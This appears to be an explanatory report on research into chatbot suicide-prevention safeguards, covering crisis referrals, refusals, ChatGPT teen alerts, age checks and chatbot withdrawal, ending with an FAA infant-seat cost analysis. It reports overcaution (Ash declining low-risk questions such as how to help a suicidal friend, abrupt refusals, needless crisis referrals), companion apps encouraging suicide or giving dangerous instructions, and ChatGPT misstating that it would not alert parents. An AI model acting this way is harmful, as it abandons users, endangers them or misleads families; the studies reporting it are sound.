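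Recognising distress is also much easier than predicting a death. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. So even a chatbot that referred only high-risk users would mostly refer people who would have survived anyway. A company therefore cannot count each referral as a life saved, though the people referred may still need help.

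### Do people contact crisis lines, and does it help?

Only a minority of people who searched online about suicide called a crisis line when they saw its information, according to earlier research summarised in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis also miss their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but, on average, have not changed behaviour. The worse people's symptoms are, the less they tend to want help, which psychologists call *help negation*.

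Chatbot users may respond differently from people using a search engine. Someone who has just put their suicidal thoughts into words might be more willing to tell a person, or might feel less need to because they already have the chatbot to talk to.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a visit from the police or an involuntary stay in hospital. American crisis lines do sometimes call the police when they judge that a caller is in immediate danger. Other people don't know that crisis lines exist. Showing a phone number solves that problem but doesn't address the fear of the police.

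There is some evidence that calling a crisis line helps. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres and found that they were less suicidal by the end of the call. The 380 callers who took part in a follow-up within three weeks also reported less hopelessness and psychological pain. However, the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have felt better anyway. The callers who did not take part in the follow-up may also have done worse than those who did.

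### What happens when a user declines help?

Many people ignore or reject a referral, so the chatbot's next reply matters too. Nepal and colleagues tested these replies in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each opened with a statement about suicide at one of three levels of severity, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act.

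Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This continued until the chatbot replied without a referral or the user had declined ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the referral unprompted.

Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed much more in *persistence*, the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 out of 10 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single decline in at least half of their conversations.

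Five of the chatbots had an older and a newer version, and the newer one persisted less in all five pairs. Average persistence dropped by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. The changes were small in the two Claude pairs, which had started near zero, and in the Gemini pair, which stayed near ten. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why persistence had fallen.

The table compares five of the chatbots. The middle two columns cover only the replies sent after the user first declined help and before the change of subject.

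| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after the user declined ten times | Replies that asked about the user's safety | Replies that asked what stood in the way of getting help | Conversations in which it returned to a referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% | 89% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 1% | 34% |
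| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% |

Persistence in recommending help is, alone, a poor measure of how well a chatbot responds. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and usually raised outside help again later. The persistence count ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that left the referral out of one reply and then repeated it would have scored the same as one that never repeated it.

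The chatbots were somewhat more persistent when users made more serious statements. On average, they kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals when a user expressed an intention to act than when a user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They also recommended help again after the subject changed in 68% of conversations involving an intention to act, compared with 40% of those involving a passive wish.

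Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked the user what stood in the way. *Gatekeeper training*, which prepares ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal, teaches them to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. Persuasion depends largely on understanding why the person refuses. Someone who fears the police might accept a suggestion to call a friend, while someone who cannot afford a therapist might need to hear about a free service.

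The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and when the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety. Such a reply might keep a frightened person talking or make human help seem unnecessary.

This last finding depends on whether a reply presents the chatbot as the user's support, a difficult judgment that Nepal and colleagues left to an AI model. In a sample of 200 replies, that model classified 35% as doing so, while three other AI models classified between 14.5% and 28% that way. The finding about persistence is more reliable, because two AI models agreed in 98.6% of cases on whether a reply contained a referral.

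The simulated user had no age or history and declined in the same words whatever the chatbot said. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the instructions and safety software that a company may add to its app. Real users may therefore see different behaviour.

### Why a referral can satisfy a rule without helping anyone

New laws in California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users who openly mention suicide to crisis services, and all 17 chatbots would have passed a test of whether they do this. A company can meet that requirement even if users never call the number they are shown. A referral is only a proxy for help, as drug poisonings were for suicide attempts in the antidepressant studies, and two uncertain steps separate it from a lower risk of suicide.

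California's annual count of referrals doesn't measure whether they help users. If a chatbot repeats a crisis line's number ten times to one user who never calls, the company's total could rise by ten. A higher count could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot was better at noticing them, or that it was repeating referrals more often or reacting to harmless remarks.

A rule requiring chatbots to keep recommending help would not necessarily be better. Suppose that, among 100 users who decline a first referral, repeating it leads 5 to contact a crisis line and 20 to leave in frustration. Repeating it does more good than harm only if the average benefit of contacting a crisis line is more than four times the average harm of leaving. The study by Nepal and colleagues could not estimate either effect because its simulated user could neither call anyone nor leave.

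Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after a user declines help once, but they don't say how many times a chatbot should try. They write that the best way to keep engaging with someone who declines help "remains untested" and ask for experiments on whether different responses lead people to seek help. An experiment could randomly assign users to a chatbot that repeats the referral, one that asks what is keeping them from getting help, or one that waits before trying again, then check whether the users sought help.

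### Can a refusal cause harm?

A chatbot can give a crisis referral and keep talking with the user. In a *refusal*, it declines to continue with a request or subject, though it may also give a crisis number. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals affect people who use chatbots for mental health support. They defined refusals broadly to include replies that steer the user to another topic.

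The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, so the researchers asked everyone to rate the psychological impact of refusals described in news stories and on Reddit, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the neutral point of 4. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the short-term ones (3.49). Most of the examples came from people who were unhappy with the refusals, so a more representative sample might have scored higher.

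In the interviews, users described how refusals had hurt them. When one remarked that alcohol made him more tired than when he was young, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side. Another felt ashamed when a chatbot said it couldn't talk about something. A third described becoming angry and sad and feeling "like I was losing a friend". One of the professionals worried that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

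A referral that helps one user can be useless to another. The user who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user was wary of the 988 crisis line because it had once checked her location, and she feared that a call could bring the police to her door.

Most of the professionals still wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, since nobody can predict how someone will take a chatbot's advice. But one said that getting only a crisis number could feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking the user to choose between a phone line and a text service, because choosing might lead them to act. Others proposed checking later whether the person had called anyone. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing,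 and to blame its own limits instead of them.

One user preferred blunt refusals to gentler ones because she could at least recognise them, while a refusal hidden in friendly paragraphs left her unsure what was going on. Tang and colleagues collected these ideas and reactions but did not test whether any of the changes would help.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the psychological damage a chatbot may do by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They compare such an ending to a therapist abandoning a patient, which can cause distress and mistrust, and suggest that it may discourage people from seeking help again.

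Ni and Yang suggest that a safety warning can hurt a distressed user by interrupting a supportive conversation. Their example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social media site, by someone who felt rejected after this happened. They did not estimate how often it happens or whether it leads to self-harm. Comparing the chatbot to a therapist may also exaggerate what the user loses, since a chatbot is not a therapist.

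Ni and Yang suggest that a chatbot should acknowledge the user's feelings, explain which of its rules limits the conversation, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step. They call this the Compassionate Completion Standard and describe it as a design hypothesis. It resembles what the professionals in the interviews wanted, but this agreement among experts is not evidence that it works.

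Sudden endings may also be less common than these accounts suggest. When Nepal and colleagues ran conversations with 17 chatbots, 14 offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after the user declined help. The other three did so much less often, but a reply without such an offer doesn't necessarily end the conversation. Companies' own apps may cut people off more often because they have additional safety software.

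### Chatbots that do too little

Too little intervention can also be dangerous. In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not direct users to help.

Rein and colleagues found a similar gap. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians had wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. This does not mean that a third of users got no referral, because most of those replies still offered some route to human help. In 18% of them, the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% the chatbot offered none at any point. As a share of all the conversations where the model recognised the crisis, that is:

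**35.3% × 18% = 6.4% with no route to help in the final reply**

**35.3% × 5.5% = 1.9% with none at any point**

These figures may differ from the 99.7% referral rate that Nepal and colleagues found partly because the studies used different tests. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service after an explicit statement about suicide. DistressBench looked for the particular actions that clinicians wanted in each case, and some of its users only hinted at their distress.

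In Rein and colleagues' evaluation, the median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising and 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model reached 74.6%, so better performance is possible. But a high score may not mean a better conversation. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that reply length affects the scores, and that they have only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgments. A long reply can satisfy many criteria and still be too much for a distressed person to read.

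Companion apps did far worse than general chatbots in a safety evaluation by researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with three Character.AI characters, the companion app Replika and four general chatbots. The simulated user was either thinking about suicide or planning it.

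The companion apps had a crisis referral rate of 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. They also averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, three times as many as the general chatbots. In 71% of the companion apps' conversations with a user planning suicide, at least one reply glorified suicide, encouraged the user to act or gave dangerous instructions. Adding a crisis number to such a conversation would satisfy a referral rule without removing the most harmful replies.

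A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot made by xAI, recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. The figure was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for GPT-5.5.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used them to judge the conversations. It may have judged GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model, too leniently, though this bias could hardly explain the whole gap between the companion apps and the general chatbots. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the results don't show whether the companion apps give users in California the referrals that state law requires.

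### An audit of real conversations

Simulated users may not talk like real ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The Ash chatbot can recommend crisis services, and separate safety software scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. To find cases the safety software had missed, the researchers had an AI model search all 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the safety software had not.

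The psychologists found signs of risk in 80 of these conversations, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-injury without any sign of suicidal intent. In one, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without giving a crisis number, and the user later wrote that "the urge went away". One comment proves little, but it shows that a conversation can count as a failure in an audit even if the user found it helpful.

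Stamatis and colleagues calculated a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the AI model had flagged. However, many of the 800 were false alarms. The safety software had caught 456 of them, so even if all of those involved a real risk, the failure rate among risky conversations would be:

**3 ÷ (456 + 80) = 0.56%**

The true rate could be much higher because the psychologists did not read the other 19,200 conversations. If one in 1,000 of those contained a risk that both the AI model and Ash missed, there would be 19 more failures. The researchers describe their figure as a lower bound.

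The audit recorded whether Ash provided crisis resources but did not record whether anyone used them. None of these chatbot studies, with real or simulated users, measured suicide attempts or deaths.

Ash's caution also made it less likely to answer low-risk questions directly. In a separate test without its safety software, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% to 44% for three versions of GPT-5. But when Stamatis and colleagues asked questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, Ash answered directly 5% of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did. For low-risk questions, which included how to help a suicidal friend, Ash answered directly 27% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the GPT-5 models. Asking why someone wants to know may sometimes be the best reply, but a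 person trying to help a friend also needs an answer.

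## What happens when chatbots check ages, alert parents or shut users out?

A user can ignore a crisis referral, but some safeguards take effect whether or not the user agrees. Companies estimate users' ages, alert parents to signs of danger and sometimes withdraw a chatbot. These measures could protect a teenager who would never ask for help. They could also anger a violent parent or take away a chatbot that a lonely person relied on.

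### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea but asked how often the product's safety systems would fail to send alerts. They wrote it for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which published its own test results on 7 October.

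The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the launch. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts in both periods from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

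| What ChatGPT's response included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

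The institute reported that ChatGPT for Teens missed 26% of warranted crisis referrals. ChatGPT missed 23% before the launch, and the difference of about six responses could easily be chance. The institute also did not count advice to involve a trusted adult as a referral, and ChatGPT gave that advice more often after the launch.

The falls in hotline referrals and questions are more worrying. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though the share that named any resource stayed at 88%. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Many of the questions ChatGPT asked before the launch were meant to find out whether the user was in immediate danger. One test message was about a friend who had said goodbye and stopped answering, and in that situation it would matter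 a great deal where the friend was.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. However, it also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not call for one.

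The test cannot show that teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two periods. The institute acknowledges this and says it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed.

### The missing alerts

In a separate test, the Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's. No parent account received an alert when testers, playing four invented teenagers, talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

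The institute did receive four alerts from two accounts that testers had used for much longer. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts from 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource, three hours and three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, another account produced two alerts from 251 such prompts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, so they may miss a teenager's first disclosure. That is possible, but four alerts are very little evidence for it.

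OpenAI also says that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours and others for longer. The delay cannot explain the lack of alerts from the accounts linked for longer, but the institute does not say how many of those there were. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft, so a parent who linked accounts during a crisis before then would not have known about the delay.

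OpenAI also told Fried that its own data showed under-18s were shown more hotline information during the test period. The increase could mean that ChatGPT was referring users more reliably, or only that more young people were using it or mentioning distress.

The institute's funding creates a possible conflict of interest. In its online summary, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute discloses that its funders include makers of products it evaluates. ABC News notes in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. According to TEACH Magazine, the institute bars funders' current employees from its advisory board. The group was not lenient, though OpenAI's money would give it a reason to be. However, alarming results bring an advocacy group attention.

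The institute fears that teen mode will give parents "false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work". Parents who expect an alert may ask their children fewer questions, which would be a form of risk compensation. The institute tested the software, not parents' behaviour, so it could not measure whether this happens. But it did find that other controls were weaker than parents might assume. A teenager could get out of parent-set study hours by deleting a tag from a message, and avoid a night-time shutdown by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made study hours easy to leave.

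Parents may also be watching the wrong product. An alert from ChatGPT would not help a teenager who confides in a Character.AI character. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, and found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers. The parents and teenagers came from different families, so the posts cannot show what any particular parent had missed.

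### How many alerts would be correct?

Even an accurate detector would send many false alerts, because few teenagers are in danger at any one time. Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts. In a given week, 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at the relevant level of risk. (OpenAI estimated that the same share of all ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.) The detector catches 90% of the teenagers at risk and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

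| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 1,350 | about 4,990 | about 6,340 |
| No alert | 150 | about 993,510 | about 993,660 |

**1,350 ÷ 6,340 = 21% of alerts are correct**

If the errors fell at random each week, about 23% of families would receive at least one false alert within a year. The real share would probably be lower, because the same teenagers would tend to trigger the software repeatedly.

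OpenAI uses human reviewers, who can reduce the number of false alerts. Suppose they reject 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. They would pass on about 1,280 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so 72% would be correct. But the number of missed teenagers would rise from 150 to about 220, and the reviewers would have to examine material from more than 6,000 teenagers' private conversations every week.

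OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that the company considers an unnecessary warning to a parent better than no warning. Whether that is right depends partly on how often the alerts are wrong, but the institute says OpenAI has not published safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check.

### What an alert does to a family

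A false alert may lead to a useful conversation between parent and teenager. It may also reveal something the teenager had a good reason to keep private, such as a question they asked for a friend. After several false alerts, parents may ignore a correct one.

A missed alert deprives a teenager of help and may also lead the parents to think nothing is wrong. In the example, only about one in 6,600 teenagers whose parents received no alert would be at risk, so the lack of an alert would be fairly reassuring. If the detector caught almost nobody, as in the institute's test of new accounts, parents would learn nothing from the lack of an alert.

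A correct alert can also put a teenager in danger. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and in one test message the user warned that their father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. If one in 20 of the linked homes in the example were unsafe, unreviewed alerts would reach about 317 unsafe homes each week, about 250 of them by mistake. Teenagers can refuse to link their accounts or unlink them later, but a controlling parent may not let them. Letting teenagers choose another adult to receive the alerts would reduce the danger.

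Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot, much as some people avoid crisis lines for fear of the police. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, users said safety measures changed how they understood their privacy. This suggests that some might say less, but it doesn't show how many.

Suppose that, in the example, a fifth of the 1,500 teenagers at risk hide their distress because they expect an alert. That leaves 1,200 for the detector to find, and correct alerts fall from 1,350 to 1,080. The other 300 also lose whatever help the chatbot might have given them, including crisis referrals. The company would record 20% fewer users at risk, which could easily look like success.

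Hiding the alerts would not solve the problem, because a teenager who found out would have good reason to feel betrayed. ChatGPT told one of the institute's testers that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were switched on.

### Age checks and privacy

Age checks can misclassify a child as an adult or an adult as a child. To test for the first error, the Youth AI Safety Institute used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and summer camp, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to teen mode, and OpenAI never asked for proof of age.

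OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on more than a user's stated age. The company says users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction would have failed. Switching an account as soon as someone types "I'm 13" could also misclassify an adult who is writing a story or asking a question for a child. But the delay could leave a child in crisis without the full protections of teen mode for up to two weeks.

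Character.AI's restrictions are also easy to get around with a false age, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service. The study also cites anecdotal evidence that young people still have access. A ban can therefore push some children into adult accounts, where they lose the protections designed for minors.

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor must either accept the restrictions or prove their age through an outside identity service. If the software made this mistake with 1% of 500 million adults, five million people would face that choice. Some would hand over personal information they would rather not share, and hackers might later steal it.

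Age checks also reduce privacy for users who never have to prove their age, because OpenAI's software estimates it by analysing what they talk about and when they use ChatGPT. The institute also objects that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, and that personalised advertising was switched on in the new teen accounts, although testers saw no advertisements. Those complaints are reasonable, but they are not about effects of the teen safeguards, since OpenAI generally uses the same defaults for adults. The privacy risk that the safeguards add comes from the extra information OpenAI needs for age prediction, identity checks and alerts.

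### When a chatbot disappears

Companies have withdrawn chatbots or their features for several reasons. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues identified 30 changes between February 2023 and May 2026 that disrupted users' relationships with AI companions. Companies made 15 of these changes, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons.

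To measure the effects of 19 of the changes, Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified the language of each post. The researchers then ran an interrupted time series analysis, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant to adjust for other events.

| Type of language | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
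|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

These increases are modest. If 1% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise that share to about 1.11%. The rise in stress also faded over the following days. But changes that removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship had larger effects. If a change that kept the relationship's main features did not affect the odds of suicidal expression, a change that removed or restricted one of those features would be expected to raise them by about 46%.

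The study does not show that any of the changes led to suicide attempts. It measured what people wrote in public, and users who were upset may have posted more often. Software may also have misclassified expressions of grief as suicidal thoughts. Unless users had completely lost access, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, which would tend to make the average effect look worse. The estimates pool all 19 changes, so they do not give a separate result for Character.AI's ban.

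Character.AI gave those users about four weeks to adjust to the ban. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes one account saying that many teenagers used such apps for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". Some users supported stronger protection for minors but wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

Users reacted much more publicly to the retirement of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users after they protested, and retired it in early 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "robotic". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

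Some of this anger concerned how OpenAI had treated its users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found 8,548 about people's experiences with the model and about 8,800 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. These posts came mostly from people who cared enough to campaign, so they cannot show how common such distress was. Do and colleagues classified the 2025 withdrawal as product development rather than a safety measure, but losing a companion may hurt just as much whatever the company's reason.

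An earlier case shows that users can feel this loss even when the chatbot remains available. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, amid regulatory pressure and safety concerns. About half of its users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the removal as a natural experiment. According to Do and colleagues, the paper found that users could feel their companion had become someone else, mourn the loss and suffer worse mental health.

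### Where users went

Some users who lose access to a chatbot try to replace it, and the replacement may be safer or less safe. When the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Banks collected responses from 58 users, many of whom described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. In the Singapore evaluation of simulated crises, companion apps gave far fewer crisis referrals than general chatbots, so someone who moved from ChatGPT to one of those apps could be worse off.

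Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when companies withdrew a chatbot without offering practical help, such as a way to save conversations or keep using the old version. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they had advance warning that an interaction would end.

However, restoring a chatbot for a few months and then removing it again could prolong some users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), based on discussions among users of AI companions, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Those who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure.

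### Who might be better off?

Losing access to a chatbot may help some people by leaving them more time for human company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 adult ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Browser software blocked more than 30 services.

Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in participants' emotional state.

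These results may not apply to people who depend on a chatbot for emotional support. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who would find that hardest were probably the least likely to volunteer.

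*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, a group closer to the people affected by a ban, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But nobody assigned users to stay or leave, and most of the original group did not answer the second survey. Some people may have stopped because their lives were already improving and they needed the chatbot less, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a company forces someone to stop.

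## How can net effects be estimated before a safeguard is introduced?

In the United States, a child under two may fly on a parent's lap but must ride in a safety seat in a car. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that a child is safer in a safety seat on a plane too, but it has declined to require one because some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous.

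The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) puts numbers on both sides. Families flying with an infant averaged 2.2 people plus the infant, so they would have to buy 3.2 tickets instead of 2.2, which would cost 45% more. The FAA assumed that the extra cost would move these trips to the roads over ten years:

| One-way distance | Share of families who would drive | Trips moved to the roads | Extra miles driven |
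|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 miles | 33% | 5.8 million | 2.0 billion |
| 500–749 miles | 22% | 2.6 million | 1.6 billion |
| 750–999 miles | 15% | 2.1 million | 1.9 billion |
| 1,000–1,499 miles | 5% | 0.8 million | 0.9 billion |
| All trips, including longer ones | 14% | 11.3 million | 6.4 billion |

For the risk of driving, the FAA started with the death rate on interstate highways. It raised the rate because these cars would carry more people than usual, and lowered it because parents drive more carefully than average. The result was 11.3 deaths per billion miles:

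**6.4 billion miles × 11.3 deaths per billion miles = 72 deaths**

The FAA expected the rule to save at most one infant, compared with those 72 deaths. Safety seats could have saved three infants in the previous 32 years, in crashes in 1987, 1989 and 1994.

### The safety board's objections

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first asked the FAA to require child seats in 1990. According to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), the board objected to an earlier version of the estimate because the figures for costs and switching were based on incomplete information. The FAA began work on a rule in 1998 anyway, but told the board in January 2004 that it would run an education campaign instead.

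The switching rates are the weakest part of the estimate. The FAA assumed, without measuring, that a third of families would drive on the shortest trips and a smaller share on longer ones. It concedes that nobody has firmly established how strongly air fares affect the choice between flying and driving.

Some critics also distrust the FAA's motives. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, wrote in AIN's *Where is the FAA’s “Diversion” Theory* that the argument looked like a pretext for avoiding a rule the airlines did not want. An aviation safety consultant told CNN (2025) to "follow the money". The FAA may well have cared about airlines' profits, but its arithmetic could still be right.

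The NTSB also argues that it is unfair for infants on laps to travel less safely than adults in seat belts. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, leaving a hole in the cabin wall. Three infants were on laps at least five rows away, and none was hurt, but a parent beside the hole might have lost hold of a child. Turbulence is a more common danger. In a 2021 research report, the NTSB described a flight on which turbulence threw an infant several rows from her mother. The infant was unhurt, and the board knew of no infant who had been seriously injured in such an event.

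After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB repeated that a safety seat is the safest place for an infant, but it did not issue a new call for a rule requiring one. It had closed its last such call in 2013. It again asked the FAA to study why parents do or don't use the seats, and asked airline groups to encourage their use. The FAA told CNN that it still feared families would drive instead of fly. Infants could still fly on laps in September 2026. That month, *Allow Carriers on Planes* (Kaufman, 2026) called the decision not to require the seats a favourite example of thoughtful rulemaking.

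### How wrong could the estimate be?

Analysts can judge a rule requiring child restraints on planes without knowing exactly how many families would drive instead of flying. *Break-even analysis* calculates how many would have to drive before the rule did more harm than good. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) did this calculation with air crash data from 1982 to 2001 in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*.

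They estimated that safety seats would save about 0.4 children a year. Their inputs imply that if every family with a young child drove instead of flying, about 13 more people a year would die on the roads and about 5 fewer in the air, a net increase of about 8. The rule would therefore break even if this share of families switched:

**0.4 ÷ 8 = 5%**

The more exact figure was 5.4%. Newman and colleagues then varied their assumptions to see how far it moved:

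| Assumption | Break-even share of families |
|---|---|
| Central case: 300 extra miles of driving per flight avoided, at three-tenths of the average driver's risk | 5.4% |
| 200 miles instead of 300 | About 13% |
| A fifth of the average driver's risk | About 12% |
| The average driver's risk | About 1% |

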